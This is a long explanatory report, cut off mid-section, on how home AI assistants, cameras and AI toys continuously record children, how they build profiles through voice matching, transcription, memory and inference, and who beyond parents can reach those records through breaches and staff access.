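# Continuous Monitoring of Children at Home by AI Assistants: Effects, Law, Limits and Audits

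## What does it mean for a home AI assistant to monitor a child continuously?

A home AI assistant is software that uses a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language) and works through household devices such as speakers, cameras, toys and phones. It answers requests and can also act or send reports without being asked. Monitoring is continuous when it runs all day by default, whether or not the child is using the device. Adults buy these devices, set them up and hold the accounts, but the devices also record children, either because a parent wants that or only because the child is in the room.

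### From the speaker that waits to the assistant that reports

Smart speakers spread through homes about a decade ago. In the early ones, the microphone is always on, but a small program on the device checks the sound only for a wake word, such as "Alexa". When the program finds a match, the speaker starts recording and sends the speech to the company's servers, which work out the command and return a reply. The speaker then goes back to checking for the wake word. Sometimes a line from the television or a similar-sounding name starts a recording by mistake, which is called a false activation. Apart from those mistakes, the company's record of a child who lives with such a speaker is roughly a list of what the child asked for, such as songs, jokes and timers.

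The newer assistants do not need a command. According to Axios' *AI moves into family life*, they can remember conversations, infer household patterns and adapt to individual family members. Memory here means notes that an assistant keeps between conversations or events and retrieves later. Inferred data means facts about a person, such as mood, health or interests, that the system works out without anyone supplying them.

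Suppose a nine-year-old comes home from school with a friend, quarrels with her brother and goes to her room without eating. She hasn't asked any device for anything, so an older smart speaker would have no record of the afternoon. An assistant with a camera, a microphone and a memory could record that she arrived with a friend, quarrelled and didn't eat, and could message her mother at work. A month later, her mother could ask it whether the girl has seemed unhappy lately, and its answer would be inferred data. The girl's profile is everything the system stores or infers about her, and she can have one without having an account.

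Products differ in how much they monitor children. An older smart speaker is a borderline case. Its microphone runs all day, but it discards almost everything it picks up, and the child can mostly tell when it is recording because she has just spoken to it. A camera that films the living room and writes a summary for the parents is a clear case of continuous monitoring, even if it saves clips only when something moves, because children move a lot.

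### The products in late 2026

Google's Gemini for Home replaces Google Assistant on the company's speakers and displays, and it can also describe what Google's home cameras film. Amazon's Alexa+, the language-model version of Alexa, holds longer conversations than the original, carries out tasks and has a children's mode. AI toys put a microphone and a chatbot inside a plush animal or a small robot. AI baby monitors film the cot and analyse the baby's sleep or breathing. Phone-monitoring apps for older children track a phone's location or scan its messages, and send alerts to a parent. Unlike home speakers, these apps can also monitor the child outside the house.

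Meta sells Muse, an AI agent, to adults, but it can also reach children. An agent is a language-model program that breaks a request into steps and works through them using other apps and websites, according to *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, a critique from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group. EPIC warns that the word "agent" can wrongly suggest a duty to act in the user's interest. Muse came out on September 8, 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described a chat window with something more proactive and long-running behind it than a typical chatbot. Donevan, Ermyas and Pfeiffer (2026) reported for NPR in *Meta's Muse* that people had downloaded it millions of times by the end of that month.

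According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the Muse agent keeps working after its owner closes the app, offers suggestions unprompted and acts on details the owner mentioned only once. In one of Meta's examples, Muse recalls friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations to a dinner party. Those friends need not have an account. A child's allergy, school or bad week could enter Muse's memory the same way, through what a parent types or through the parent's email. *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026) raised this problem for anyone on the edges of a user's life. According to *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026), 3.9 billion Meta users could feed the agent's memory of friends, family and contacts.

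Muse's first hardware of its own was Muse Charm, a keychain-size device. Meta unveiled it in September and promised to bring Muse to its smart glasses as well, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). The Charm costs $299, and its US launch date was December 3. 720 The Voice's *Meta Launches Muse Charm AI Device For $299* (2026) lists voice interaction, two cameras and a 5G connection that lets the device work on its own after setup. Its small touchscreen mainly shows a mascot that owners can customise, as TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026) noted.

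TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?*, published in November, quotes warnings from child-safety campaigners and several AI experts that Meta's Charm, which carries an 18+ label but looks like a toy, poses severe risks to children and teenagers. The article also mentions "always-on microphones and ambient recording", whereas Meta sells the Charm as an agent and notetaker that the owner reaches with one press. If the microphone opens only at a press, the Charm is closer to the old speaker than to continuous monitoring, unless someone leaves the note-taking on. The article appeared about three weeks before the launch, so Meta is probably the better source on how the button works. However, its sales page is weak evidence of what the microphone does between presses, so that question remains open. In either case, the 18+ label restricts only who may hold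 an account, and children may still be in the room when the Charm is used.

Meta wants a larger place in the home than its current products have. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, summarised an August 2026 essay by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Zuckerberg imagined an assistant that works "24/7" and is in the room while its owner sleeps, lifts weights or bakes cookies with a daughter, who is not the customer.

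OpenAI's speaker is still a plan, and public knowledge of it comes from press reports. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a February report by The Information that the speaker would have a camera and would learn about its users and their surroundings. *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) summarised a July Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the project, that the speaker would have no screen, would use a camera and other sensors, would have access to personal information such as the owner's emails, and was designed to grow more proactive over time. A rechargeable battery would let the owner carry it from room to room. For a child, this portability may matter as much as the camera, since it is harder for a family to learn what a camera covers when it has no fixed place. Later coverage,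 including Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?*, reported a doughnut shape, a price above $300 and an ongoing legal dispute with Apple.

According to Horne's summary, OpenAI planned to unveil the speaker in 2026 and release it in 2027. No report of an unveiling had appeared by early December. DoNews' *OpenAI将于2027年推出首款AI硬件产品* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's Mark Gurman still expected the product in 2027 as of December 6, though it is a machine-written Chinese news brief and so a weak source. The design could change before release.

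### How many families use them

Voice assistants are common in homes with small children. Brookings' *Generation AI starts early* (2026) gives survey figures showing that about six in ten parents of children aged 2 to 8 report that their child interacts with one, and half say the child does so at least once a day. In a Lurie Children's Hospital survey cited by Axios, 81% of parents have used AI to help with parenting tasks. Axios also cites a Pew Research finding that 64% of US teenagers use chatbots.

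These figures all measure use, so they are only a loose guide to monitoring. The 81% includes a parent who asks a chatbot for a packed-lunch idea, but a baby asleep under a camera that analyses her breathing would not count as a user. Screen-time figures have the same limitation. Brookings cites an average of about two and a half hours a day for children up to age 8, but a device that monitors continuously also covers the hours when the child ignores it. None of these surveys measures how many households run an assistant that observes, remembers and reports on a child all day.

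Cost will affect that number. Sarah Dooley, who founded a business called AI-Empowered Mom, told Axios that the barriers of price and technical knowledge are "next to nothing". Brookings finds that, globally, subscription fees put most AI products for young children out of reach of most families. Both can be right, because the families in question are mostly urban, English-speaking and in North America or Europe, and for them a home assistant is cheap.

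### Who is watching

"Monitoring" covers at least three activities, and arguments about home assistants often go wrong by confusing them. Parents may watch a child through the device by opening the camera feed, reading a summary or asking the assistant what happened after school. The company that runs the service may collect data on the child to operate the product, improve its models or sell something. Outsiders may also gain access, such as a hacker or a stranger who buys the speaker second-hand while it is still signed in to the family's account.

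The complaints about Muse show that distrust of the company, fear of attackers and objections to parental monitoring are different concerns. Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant quoted by ABC News, would not trust Meta with so much personal information. Patrick Wardle, a security specialist in the same article, worried that the access Muse needs could let attackers "invisibly hijack" a user's digital life. Neither was talking about parents. A fifteen-year-old whose father reads a daily digest of her phone calls would still have a grievance even if Meta were honest and its servers were perfectly secure.

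Limiting what a company collects and limiting what a parent sees require different remedies. Meta has promised a version of Muse that encrypts the owner's data with a key that only the owner holds, so that Meta could not read it. That would substantially address company collection, but the parent would hold the key and could still see the child's data. Similarly, a family could agree that nobody looks at the bedroom camera and still leave the footage on a company's servers.

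The main reason to treat the three together is that they contribute to one another. A parent who turns on all-day recording for safety also creates a store of data that the company holds and a thief could steal.

### Why parents want it

Most parents who install such a device want to look after their children when they cannot watch them in person, not to spy on them. Small children choke, climb and wander off, and a parent cannot stand over a cot all night. School often ends hours before work does. A parent on a late shift can get a message that the front door opened at four and that both children are in the kitchen, instead of making a phone call that the children may not answer. Some families also rely on these messages in place of a babysitter they cannot afford.

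The case for continuous monitoring is strongest for some disabled children. A child with epilepsy may have a seizure while everyone else is asleep. Some autistic children leave the house without warning and don't understand the danger of traffic. A child who does not speak cannot tell her parents what happened while a paid carer was with her, so a recording may be their only account. Monitoring can also give these children more freedom, because they can play alone in a room where an adult would otherwise have to sit.

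Families also use AI assistants for convenience, which can give the assistants data about children even if nobody in the home has decided to monitor them. Axios mentions Jesse Genet, a former startup chief executive with a blended family of seven children, whose AI agents buy groceries and help run the homeschooling schedule. Agents need information about the children to help with that schedule.

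Still, each of these reasons supports only a fairly specific kind of monitoring. A seizure alarm needs one kind of signal from one child at night. The parent on the late shift only needs to know that the children are home. A general assistant that keeps notes on the whole household gathers far more than either purpose requires, so neither purpose justifies keeping those notes.

### Why a child's position differs from an adult's

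Adults such as flatmates and grandmothers also end up in the records of devices they did not choose. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Axios that when one person in a home engages with AI, the device or model "affects everyone in the household". But a flatmate, unlike a child, can object as an equal, unplug the device or, at worst, move out.

A child has few of these options. She did not choose the device, and she usually cannot change its settings, because the controls belong to whoever holds the account. For example, Meta lets people see an audit trail of what its Muse agent has done, disconnect services, opt out of model training and tell Muse to "forget" particular things, but only the adult user has these controls. Some services offer child accounts, but a parent consents to the account and chooses its settings. A friend who comes over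 to play has even less control, since her own parents may not know the device exists.

Very young children don't even know that something is recording. Brookings notes that a small child cannot choose, question, consent to or even recognise the technology around her, and that the youngest children are also the most likely to believe it has human thoughts and feelings. Teenagers understand the device but have a different difficulty. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, told Axios that adolescence is a "particularly sensitive period" for social and emotional skills. She was concerned about chatbots that spare teenagers the friction of dealing with other people, so her remark isn't evidence about monitoring, but it does explain why a finding about adults may not apply to a fourteen-year-old. Maheux also stressed that the details of use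 matter, and distinguished an AI device used openly in the kitchen from a chatbot that a child uses alone in a bedroom.

A child's lack of consent cannot by itself be the objection to continuous monitoring, because parents make nearly all decisions for their children, including arguably larger ones about schools and surgery. A better objection is that monitoring does not automatically lessen as the child grows up. Parents ordinarily give up their authority gradually. They first stop checking the homework, then stop asking who was at the party. A device keeps its original settings until an adult changes them, and the notes it made about a four-year-old may still be stored when she is sixteen.

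## How does an assistant turn sounds and images into a profile of a child?

An assistant builds a profile in stages. A sensor picks up sound or images, a trigger starts a recording, and recognition software tries to identify who is present. Other software turns the recording into text. The service stores the text, keeps some of it as longer-lasting notes, looks up the relevant pieces when a parent asks a question, and draws conclusions from them. The later stages mostly use the text rather than the original sound or images, so they tend to repeat early mistakes instead of catching them.

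Google's Gemini for Home is the most useful commercial example because public help pages cover most of its features. *Homebot* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source home assistant in enough detail to follow each step of voice recognition.

### What starts a recording

At this stage, a voice assistant takes in all the sound in the room and outputs a signal to start recording. Homebot checks for its wake word on the device, as the early smart speakers did, so ordinary conversation does not leave the device. Recordings made after the wake word often leave the home. According to WashU (Washington University in St. Louis), Amazon wants Alexa's recordings in its cloud because smart speakers lack the processing power to run large AI models. Three Echo models offered processing on the device, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that Amazon would withdraw the option on March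 28, 2025. Customers would get a setting that makes Amazon delete each recording after Alexa handles the request.

Cameras usually start recording when something moves. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle can begin a recorded event. The camera captures sound for the event's description only after the event begins, and only nine kinds of sound: doorbells, barking, footsteps, breaking glass, loud banging, sirens, thuds, gunshots, and screaming or crying. An owner can also search for these sounds afterwards, as Sharma (2026) reported in November in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts*.

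Under this rule, a girl who lies still in bed and cries may add nothing to the record, but if she walks down the hall crying, the description can mention it. The description won't include what she says, because Google supports only non-verbal sounds, but the clip may still contain her words. Subscribers to the more expensive plan can also get ten days of continuous video, according to Google's online store, and that video needs no trigger.

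### When the trigger is wrong

False activations are an old problem. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) measured them on 11 smart speakers, using a light sensor on each speaker's indicator lamp to detect when it activated. Two reviewers independently confirmed that nobody had said the wake word, and excluded activations caused by closely related words, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa". The researchers also separated activations that only the speaker's software accepted from those that the company's servers accepted too. Not every company reports the first kind to its customers, so a parent who reads the history may see only some of the mistakes.

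Mistakes that go undetected can look normal. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) describes a television line that resembles the wake word. The speech recogniser turns it into a clean, complete sentence, with nothing to show that the words weren't meant for the assistant. The assistant could therefore store a film character's question about running away from home in its history as though someone in the family had asked it.

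The same Samsung team had people label 3,667 interactions from a commercial assistant, and 1,309 of them, or 36%, were unintentional. That share describes a test set, not the rate in an average home. The errors were hard to remove. At one setting, a second check that remembered earlier mistakes caught only 41% of the unintentional activations, compared with 25% without that memory, while accepting about 93% of genuine requests made in difficult conditions such as background noise.

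Companies are also reducing how often people need the wake word. According to Google's launch post for *Gemini for Home*, a user can say "let's chat" once and then talk without the wake word. A related setting, Continued Conversation, keeps the microphone open for follow-up questions. Gadget Hacks reported that the setting applies to everyone in the home, including guests, and that Google published no false-activation rates with the update. Google said in June 2026 that Gemini had become better at filtering out accidental triggers and background speech, according to Android Authority.

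*Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations* (Sowański, Leszczyński and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can tell, without a wake word, whether someone is talking to it. The test used artificial conversations among several speakers. A general-purpose voice model from OpenAI, gpt-realtime-mini, answered nearly everything meant for it, but it stayed silent for only 18.6% of the speech that wasn't meant for it, which came to about 517 false activations an hour. During open-ended debates, it never stayed silent. Small models trained for the job did far better. The published scores of the best one imply about 24 false activations over the test's 5.28 hours, or four to five an hour, which would still add up quickly in a house full of talking children. That model also missed a fifth of the follow-up questions that had no wake word. Listeners rated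 the artificial conversations well below real ones for naturalness, so the rates in a real home could be different.

### Recognising a voice

The next step takes a few seconds of speech and produces a name, or the label "guest". The program first turns the speech into an embedding, which is a list of numbers arranged so that two clips of the same voice give similar lists. The family has already enrolled by recording samples, and each sample's embedding serves as a voiceprint. The program then measures how closely the new embedding a points in the same direction as each stored one b, using cosine similarity:

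cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means no resemblance. Homebot picks the family member with the highest score and attaches that name to the request if the score reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, Homebot treats the speaker as a guest.

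Suppose a family has enrolled the voices of nine-year-old Ella and her six-year-old brother Tom. One program that Sowański and colleagues used represents a voice with an embedding of 192 numbers, but this example uses three. Ella's voiceprint is (1, 2, −2) and Tom's is (2, 1, 2). Tom's visiting friend Sam asks the speaker a question, and his voice gives (2, 2, 1). Each vector has magnitude 3, so the cosine similarity of two voices is their dot product divided by 9. Sam's similarity to Ella is (2 + 4 − 2)/9 = 0.44, and his similarity to Tom is (4 + 2 + 2)/9 = 0.89. If the threshold for a match is 0.80, the assistant records Sam's question as Tom's.

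Raising the threshold to 0.90 would keep Sam out, but it would also reject Tom more often. If Tom has a cold and his voice gives (2, −1, 2), his similarity to his own voiceprint is 7/9 = 0.78. That is lower than Sam's, so no threshold can accept Tom with a cold and still reject Sam.

Researchers summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where a program accepts the wrong person as often as it rejects the right one. Zheng, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification*, compared a program trained on adults with the same program after further training on children:

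| Speakers | Trained on adults | Retrained on children |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 30.65% | 8.90% |
| Grade 3 | 26.85% | 6.40% |
| Grade 5 | 12.55% | 3.60% |
| Grade 10 | 6.15% | 3.20% |
| Adults | 0.80% | 7.01% |

The retrained program was much better with children but almost nine times worse with adults. A third version, which first estimated whether the speaker was a child or an adult, kept the error rate at 8.90% for kindergarteners and lowered it to 1.89% for adults. Even with good training, about one comparison in eleven went wrong for the youngest children. Ying, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR*, found a similar pattern using different software, with error rates of 13.2% at ages 4 to 7, 4.4% at 8 to 10 and 3.7% at 11 to 15.

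Recognizing speakers may well be harder at home than in these tests, which used scripted speech. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) gives twins and young siblings as examples of children with similar voices. Voiceprints also go out of date as children grow. In *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification*, Shetty, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested recordings made one, two and three years apart. Their improvements cut the average error by 19.4% for the one-year gap, 13.0% for two years and only 6.1% for three.

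A failed voice match can change how the assistant treats a child. Google's *Filter Gemini for Home voice assistant responses* describes a setting that filters answers only for children with an enrolled voice, so any other child gets the same unfiltered answers as an adult.

### Recognising a face

Face recognition generally works the same way, with a face template instead of a voiceprint. According to Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*, the app asks the owner about each unfamiliar face, and the owner can save it to a library under a name. The camera adds new snapshots when it recognises the person again. If the face isn't visible, the software also uses body size and clothing colour.

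Those extra signals seem risky for children, because a seven-year-old in his older brother's old coat could match his brother in colour and nearly in size. But they address a real weakness. A 9to5Google reporter who uses the cameras every day wrote that the original feature "just doesn't work very well".

Newer Nest cameras store face data in their own memory, while older Nest cameras and Walmart's onn cameras store it in the cloud. Google also limits what younger members of the household can do. A twelve-year-old in the United States can see when the camera has recognised someone, but she can't open the face library, even if her own face is in it.

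### From a recording to a sentence

Once the assistant has a clip and perhaps a name, speech recognition turns the words into a transcript. Its accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. In tests by Ying and colleagues, the large version of OpenAI's Whisper, used without extra training, had an error rate of 43.9% for children aged 4 to 7 and 13.4% for those aged 8 to 10. A model with extra training on children's speech reduced those rates to 9.0% and 7.3%. Even at the lower rates, a transcript can reverse the meaning of what a child said by leaving out the word "not".

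For video, an AI model writes a short description of the clip. One of Google's update notes, quoted by Droid Life, includes the examples "Person kicks soccer ball" and, when the system recognises a face, "Robin drives toy car in garden". Such a description can be wrong about what is in the picture. Even an accurate one leaves out why something happened, which is often what a parent would want to know.

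Each evening, Google combines the day's events into a summary called Home Brief. The sample on its store page includes "Diana walked by," Sergei walking a dog, and a stranger in a white T-shirt. Few parents would go through dozens of clips to reconstruct a child's day, but Home Brief gives them that reconstruction every evening, whether or not they had a question in mind.

### What the assistant keeps

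Some parts of the record last longer than others. Gemini for Home can keep track of a conversation for up to 15 minutes, according to Android Authority's *Google Home's latest update tackles one of voice control's biggest annoyances* (2026). Event video lasts up to 60 days on the Advanced plan. Google keeps voice requests for 18 months by default, in what it calls Home History, and uses them to improve its services, including by training generative AI models, according to its *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. The owner can shorten the period to three months, extend it to 36, stop the automatic deletion or turn the history off.

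An assistant extracts short facts and keeps them in a separate memory, because full transcripts would be too much text to go through for each answer. According to Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*, Ask Home, the search and chat feature in the Google Home app, saves a fact after the initial setup only if the user asks for it or confirms it. With one sentence, such as Google's example "Focus my Home Brief on kids' activities", a parent can turn a general household summary into a report on the children.

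That confirmation step protects against errors, but not every assistant has it. Meta's Muse, for instance, acts on details that its owner mentioned only once. Ye and colleagues plan a memory for Homebot that would keep separate notes for each recognised family member alongside shared notes about the household. This would be convenient, but it would make a wrong voice match more harmful. Mistaking Sam for Tom now affects only one request, but with separate notes, Homebot could record Sam's dislike of fish as Tom's and keep relying on it.

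When an assistant shortens a conversation into a note, it also removes context. "Tom asked once why his stomach hurt" and "Tom gets stomach aches" are about the same length, but only the first would let a parent judge how much the complaint matters.

### Answering a parent's question

Retrieval finds the stored pieces that seem relevant to a question and usually returns them as a new sentence. One sample question in Google's launch post is "What time did the kids get home?" Google's release notes (2026) show how one answer can draw on several stores. If a parent has saved the nanny's name as Alice and later asks whether the nanny has arrived, Gemini may search for a familiar face tagged as Alice. The same steps would work for a question about "Ella's best friend". In another Google example, an owner asks when their brother Keith came to the door, and the answer gives the day, the time and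 the package he was holding in a sentence.

Since May 2026, a description of a scene can set off an automation without a parent having to ask. One example in the release notes is "Kids walk up to door".

Only adult Admins, who manage the home in Google's app, can use the AI camera features. A search for a familiar face, such as Ella's, returns every event in which the camera detected that face, including events that also show other people.

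Missing entries cause errors that are harder to notice. If Ella comes in through the back door and only the front door has a camera, the search finds no arrival. The accurate answer would be "no camera recorded her", but a parent at work may take that to mean she isn't home.

### Working out what nobody said

After the assistant has reported what its sensors picked up, the last step, attribute inference, produces the inferred data. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) writes this step as ŷ = M(P(t)), where t is text linked to a person and P(t) is the same text inside a prompt that asks for certain attributes, such as age or location. M is the language model and ŷ is its list of guesses. The score is the number of correct guesses.

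Language models are good at inferring personal attributes. Staab and colleagues were the first to study this ability in these models, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), and found that they could infer various attributes from text. Tömekçe and colleagues then tested images and found that more capable models guessed more accurately. If that still holds, the models of late 2026 should guess more accurately than those in either study.

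*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) came closer to conditions in the home by combining text with pictures. One model read a synthetic person's posts, a second examined the images, and a third merged their findings into a profile of 12 private attributes. The six leading models tested were faster and more accurate than people at this task. A home assistant could similarly merge requests made to a speaker with descriptions of camera images. The assistant's memory could be another source, since *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) cites research that recovered private information from an agent's memory just by querying the agent.

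The models are good at this because they can combine weak signals scattered across a text, according to *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026). However, none of these results gives an accuracy rate for inferences about a child at home. The benchmarks mostly use what people write, and they ask for checkable facts, such as a person's age. If a mother asks whether her daughter has seemed unhappy lately, the assistant has to rely on descriptions that the girl didn't write, and there is no established answer to check its reply against. The models will probably find a pattern in the record, but it is much less certain that the pattern means what they suggest.

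### One invented week

The week and the assistant below are invented. The assistant combines camera descriptions like Google's with Homebot's voice matching, and it saves notes to memory without asking. Ella, Tom and Sam are the children from the voice example, and Nora is Ella's best friend.

| Time | What happened | What the assistant stored |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 22:50 | Ella gets a glass of water | "Ella walks to kitchen" |
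| Tuesday, 07:40 | Her mother restocks the medicine cabinet | Children's painkiller on the shopping list |
| Tuesday, 16:05 | Ella comes home without Nora, who has a piano lesson | "Ella arrives alone" |
| Wednesday, 16:10 | Tom brings Sam home | "Tom and another child arrive" |
| Wednesday, 16:45 | Sam asks the speaker why his stomach hurts | A health question from Tom |
| Wednesday, 23:15 | Ella fetches a book | "Ella walks through living room" |
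| Thursday, 18:30 | Her father drops a pan while her parents are cooking | "Two adults in kitchen, loud crashing" |
| Thursday, 19:00 | Her mother removes Nora's party from Saturday because Nora's family has moved it | A cancelled calendar entry |
| Friday, 07:10 | Ella snoozes her alarm for the second time | A request from Ella |
| Friday, 17:30 | Her father leaves for a work trip | "Man leaves house with suitcase" |

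On Sunday, the mother asks how the children have been. The assistant concludes that Ella is sleeping badly from the two late walks and the snoozed alarm, which is roughly right, since she has been staying up to read. It also concludes that Tom may have a recurring stomach problem, based on a painkiller that nobody took and a question that Sam asked. It infers that Ella seems to have fallen out with Nora from the fact that she came home alone and the party disappeared from the calendar. It also infers that there may be tension between the parents from a crash in the kitchen on Thursday and a suitcase on Friday.

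Every stored entry except Sam's question is accurate, but three of the four conclusions are wrong. The stomach problem shows how errors build up, because that conclusion depends on the voice match, the transcript and the inference all being right. If each is right nine times in ten and the errors are independent, all three are right only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The mother can dismiss the conclusion about her marriage at once because she was in the kitchen and knows about the trip, but she can't do the same with the one about Nora. She asked because she didn't know how things were going, so she is most likely to believe the answers she is least able to check. The prompts in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* at least make the model explain each guess and rate its certainty. A spoken answer in the kitchen could easily leave out the explanation and the rating.

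The correct conclusion also does Ella some harm, because she loses a small secret. She never told the assistant or her parents that she reads after bedtime.

### How a child without an account enters an adult's profile

Sam, a six-year-old visitor in this invented home, has no account or enrolled voice, and he does not know that the speaker saved his question under Tom's name. According to Google's page on guests, if a Gemini for Home device does not recognise a visitor's voice, it may save the request, but not the audio, to the owner's Google account. Guest Mode deletes this activity automatically, but someone has to turn it on, and a child of Sam's age is unlikely to ask for that.

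A child can end up in the record more easily if they have no account. In May 2026, Google did not yet support early access to Gemini for Home in homes with a Family Link child account, which a parent supervises. That restriction did not apply to homes where the child had no account.

Goldsmiths, University of London's *Children 'need protection' from AI home tech* summarises a report that Veronica Barassi, then at Goldsmiths, made to Britain's data protection regulator before language models reached home speakers. Barassi argued that household devices aimed at adults mix children's data into adult profiles. She called the result "home life data", meaning family, household and contextual information that does not belong neatly to one person. Terms and conditions refer instead to personal data, as though each piece belonged to a single person.

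The invented week fits her description well. The painkiller is on the mother's shopping list, but it became a fact about Tom. The cancelled party is in the mother's calendar and involves two girls. Researchers know fairly little about what companies do with such mixed data. *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (Shouli, Bobkova and Shrestha, 2025) reviewed 171 papers on recording by smart devices and young people's privacy, and found less work on how anyone uses or exploits the data than on regulation.

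Mixed data is also hard to separate. Deleting a face from Google's library erases the snapshots used to recognise that person, but voice history and saved facts have their own delete controls. If Sam's parents asked for everything the household had on their son, Ella's mother would have to search her own account, search under Tom's name, and find every clip of "another child".

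## Who besides the parents can reach the recordings and the profile?

Ella's mother can search the household's record in her own account, but people other than parents can also reach such records. The evidence of harm to children is strongest for intruders, some of whom have taunted children through cameras in their rooms. It is weaker for company staff, whose known abuses mostly involved adults, and weaker still for people who work in the home. Former partners, buyers of a failed company, advertisers and the police can also reach the records, and their access could harm a child, though no such harm has been documented.

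### Intruders and careless security

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Ring, a camera maker owned by Amazon. According to the FTC, intruders reached the videos, live streams and account profiles of about 55,000 US customers. They tried passwords stolen from other websites, or ran software that guessed passwords hundreds or thousands of times. Employees, outside researchers and journalists had warned Ring, but it did not introduce a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, until 2019.

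Some intruders used the cameras' speakers to taunt several children with racist slurs and to threaten to hurt a family if it didn't pay a ransom. In at least 20 instances, an intruder kept access for more than a month, according to Good Morning America's report on the complaint. Ring had sold more than a million indoor cameras since 2016, and customers routinely used them as baby monitors and in children's bedrooms, according to the complaint as posted on the website Clym.

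The evidence for this route is more direct than for any other, because the FTC described specific acts against specific children. But Ring settled for $5.8 million in refunds, so the allegations were never tested at trial. The FTC also counted accounts, not children, so nobody knows how many children lived in those homes or how many heard a stranger's voice through a camera.

AI toys have since exposed transcripts of children's conversations and their personal details. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, Thacker (2026) reported that a friend spent about half an hour looking into the toy company Bondu before finding its internal control panel, which let in anyone with a Google account. The panel held transcripts of every child's conversations with the toy, along with names, birth dates, relatives' names, likes, dislikes and the goals parents had set. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes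 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*, which relayed a WIRED report, put the total at more than 50,000 chat logs.

Bondu took the panel offline ten minutes after receiving the full report, and its access logs showed no other intruder. The company already deleted audio automatically after a set period, but this did not protect the transcripts. A US senator demanded answers the following month, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy* (2026).

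Staff for Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal tested a Miko 3 toy robot by capturing its internet traffic. They found that anyone could download the toy's side of thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of conversations with children, according to a February letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026). The children's words were missing, but the toy's replies often included names and details of the conversation, according to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, a statement from Senator Blumenthal's office. Miko removed the files after the senators wrote to the company.

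A much larger exposure became public in October 2026. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarised an investigation by The Verge into Eiliko, a small companion robot. The security researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko, and more than 31,000 of the user profiles belonged to children. The service had also inferred personality traits, and its profile of a 52-year-old woman said she "has difficulty trusting family members". Azdoufal searched the database for "suicide" and found passages in which users had asked about death.

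Azdoufal could change the record as well as read it. He rewrote the memory of an Eiliko that a reporter had bought for the test. The robot then called the reporter by the wrong name, said that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident and, in a later test, gave sexually explicit commands. The reporter knew about the experiment, but a six-year-old would have no reason to suspect that a stranger had tampered with the toy.

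Even a device that nobody bought for monitoring can let a stranger see and hear inside the home. Fortune (2026) reported that Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his own robot vacuum with a game controller, found that he could reach nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, including their live cameras and microphones.

Researchers found and reported all of these recent security holes, and no child is known to have been a victim of them. That is some reassurance for Bondu's customers, because the company checked its logs, but less for Eiliko's, because Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure. Criminals have taken such data before. Someone leaked user data and children's voice messages from CloudPets, a brand of connected teddy bears, and held the data to ransom, according to the security researcher Troy Hunt. A person who had found more than 820,000 users in the exposed data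 tried three times to warn the company and got no reply.

### Company staff and contractors

According to the FTC, any Ring employee or contractor could also watch customers' private videos. One employee spent several months viewing thousands of recordings from female customers' cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms, and stopped only after another employee discovered it. Ring then restricted access, but it couldn't tell how many others had done the same because it hadn't tracked who watched which videos.

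Ring had also trained its algorithms on customers' videos without their consent. The settlement required Ring to delete the models and algorithms it had built from videos it reviewed unlawfully, as well as face templates it had collected before 2018. The FTC brought a separate case against Amazon over keeping children's Alexa voice recordings.

The FTC did not describe any child harmed by Ring's staff, but this is weak evidence that none was. A child notices when an intruder shouts at her through a camera, but neither she nor her parents would notice an employee watching silently, and Ring had no reliable way to detect it. This may partly explain why there is more evidence of harm by intruders than by staff.

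Small companies have the same problem. Thacker wrote that everyone at Bondu shared the customer-support work, so the whole team could see children's conversations. Searchable written descriptions of camera footage would probably also make abuse quicker. Ring's employee went through thousands of videos, but someone with these descriptions could find every clip of a girl in her bedroom with one query.

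### People who work in the home

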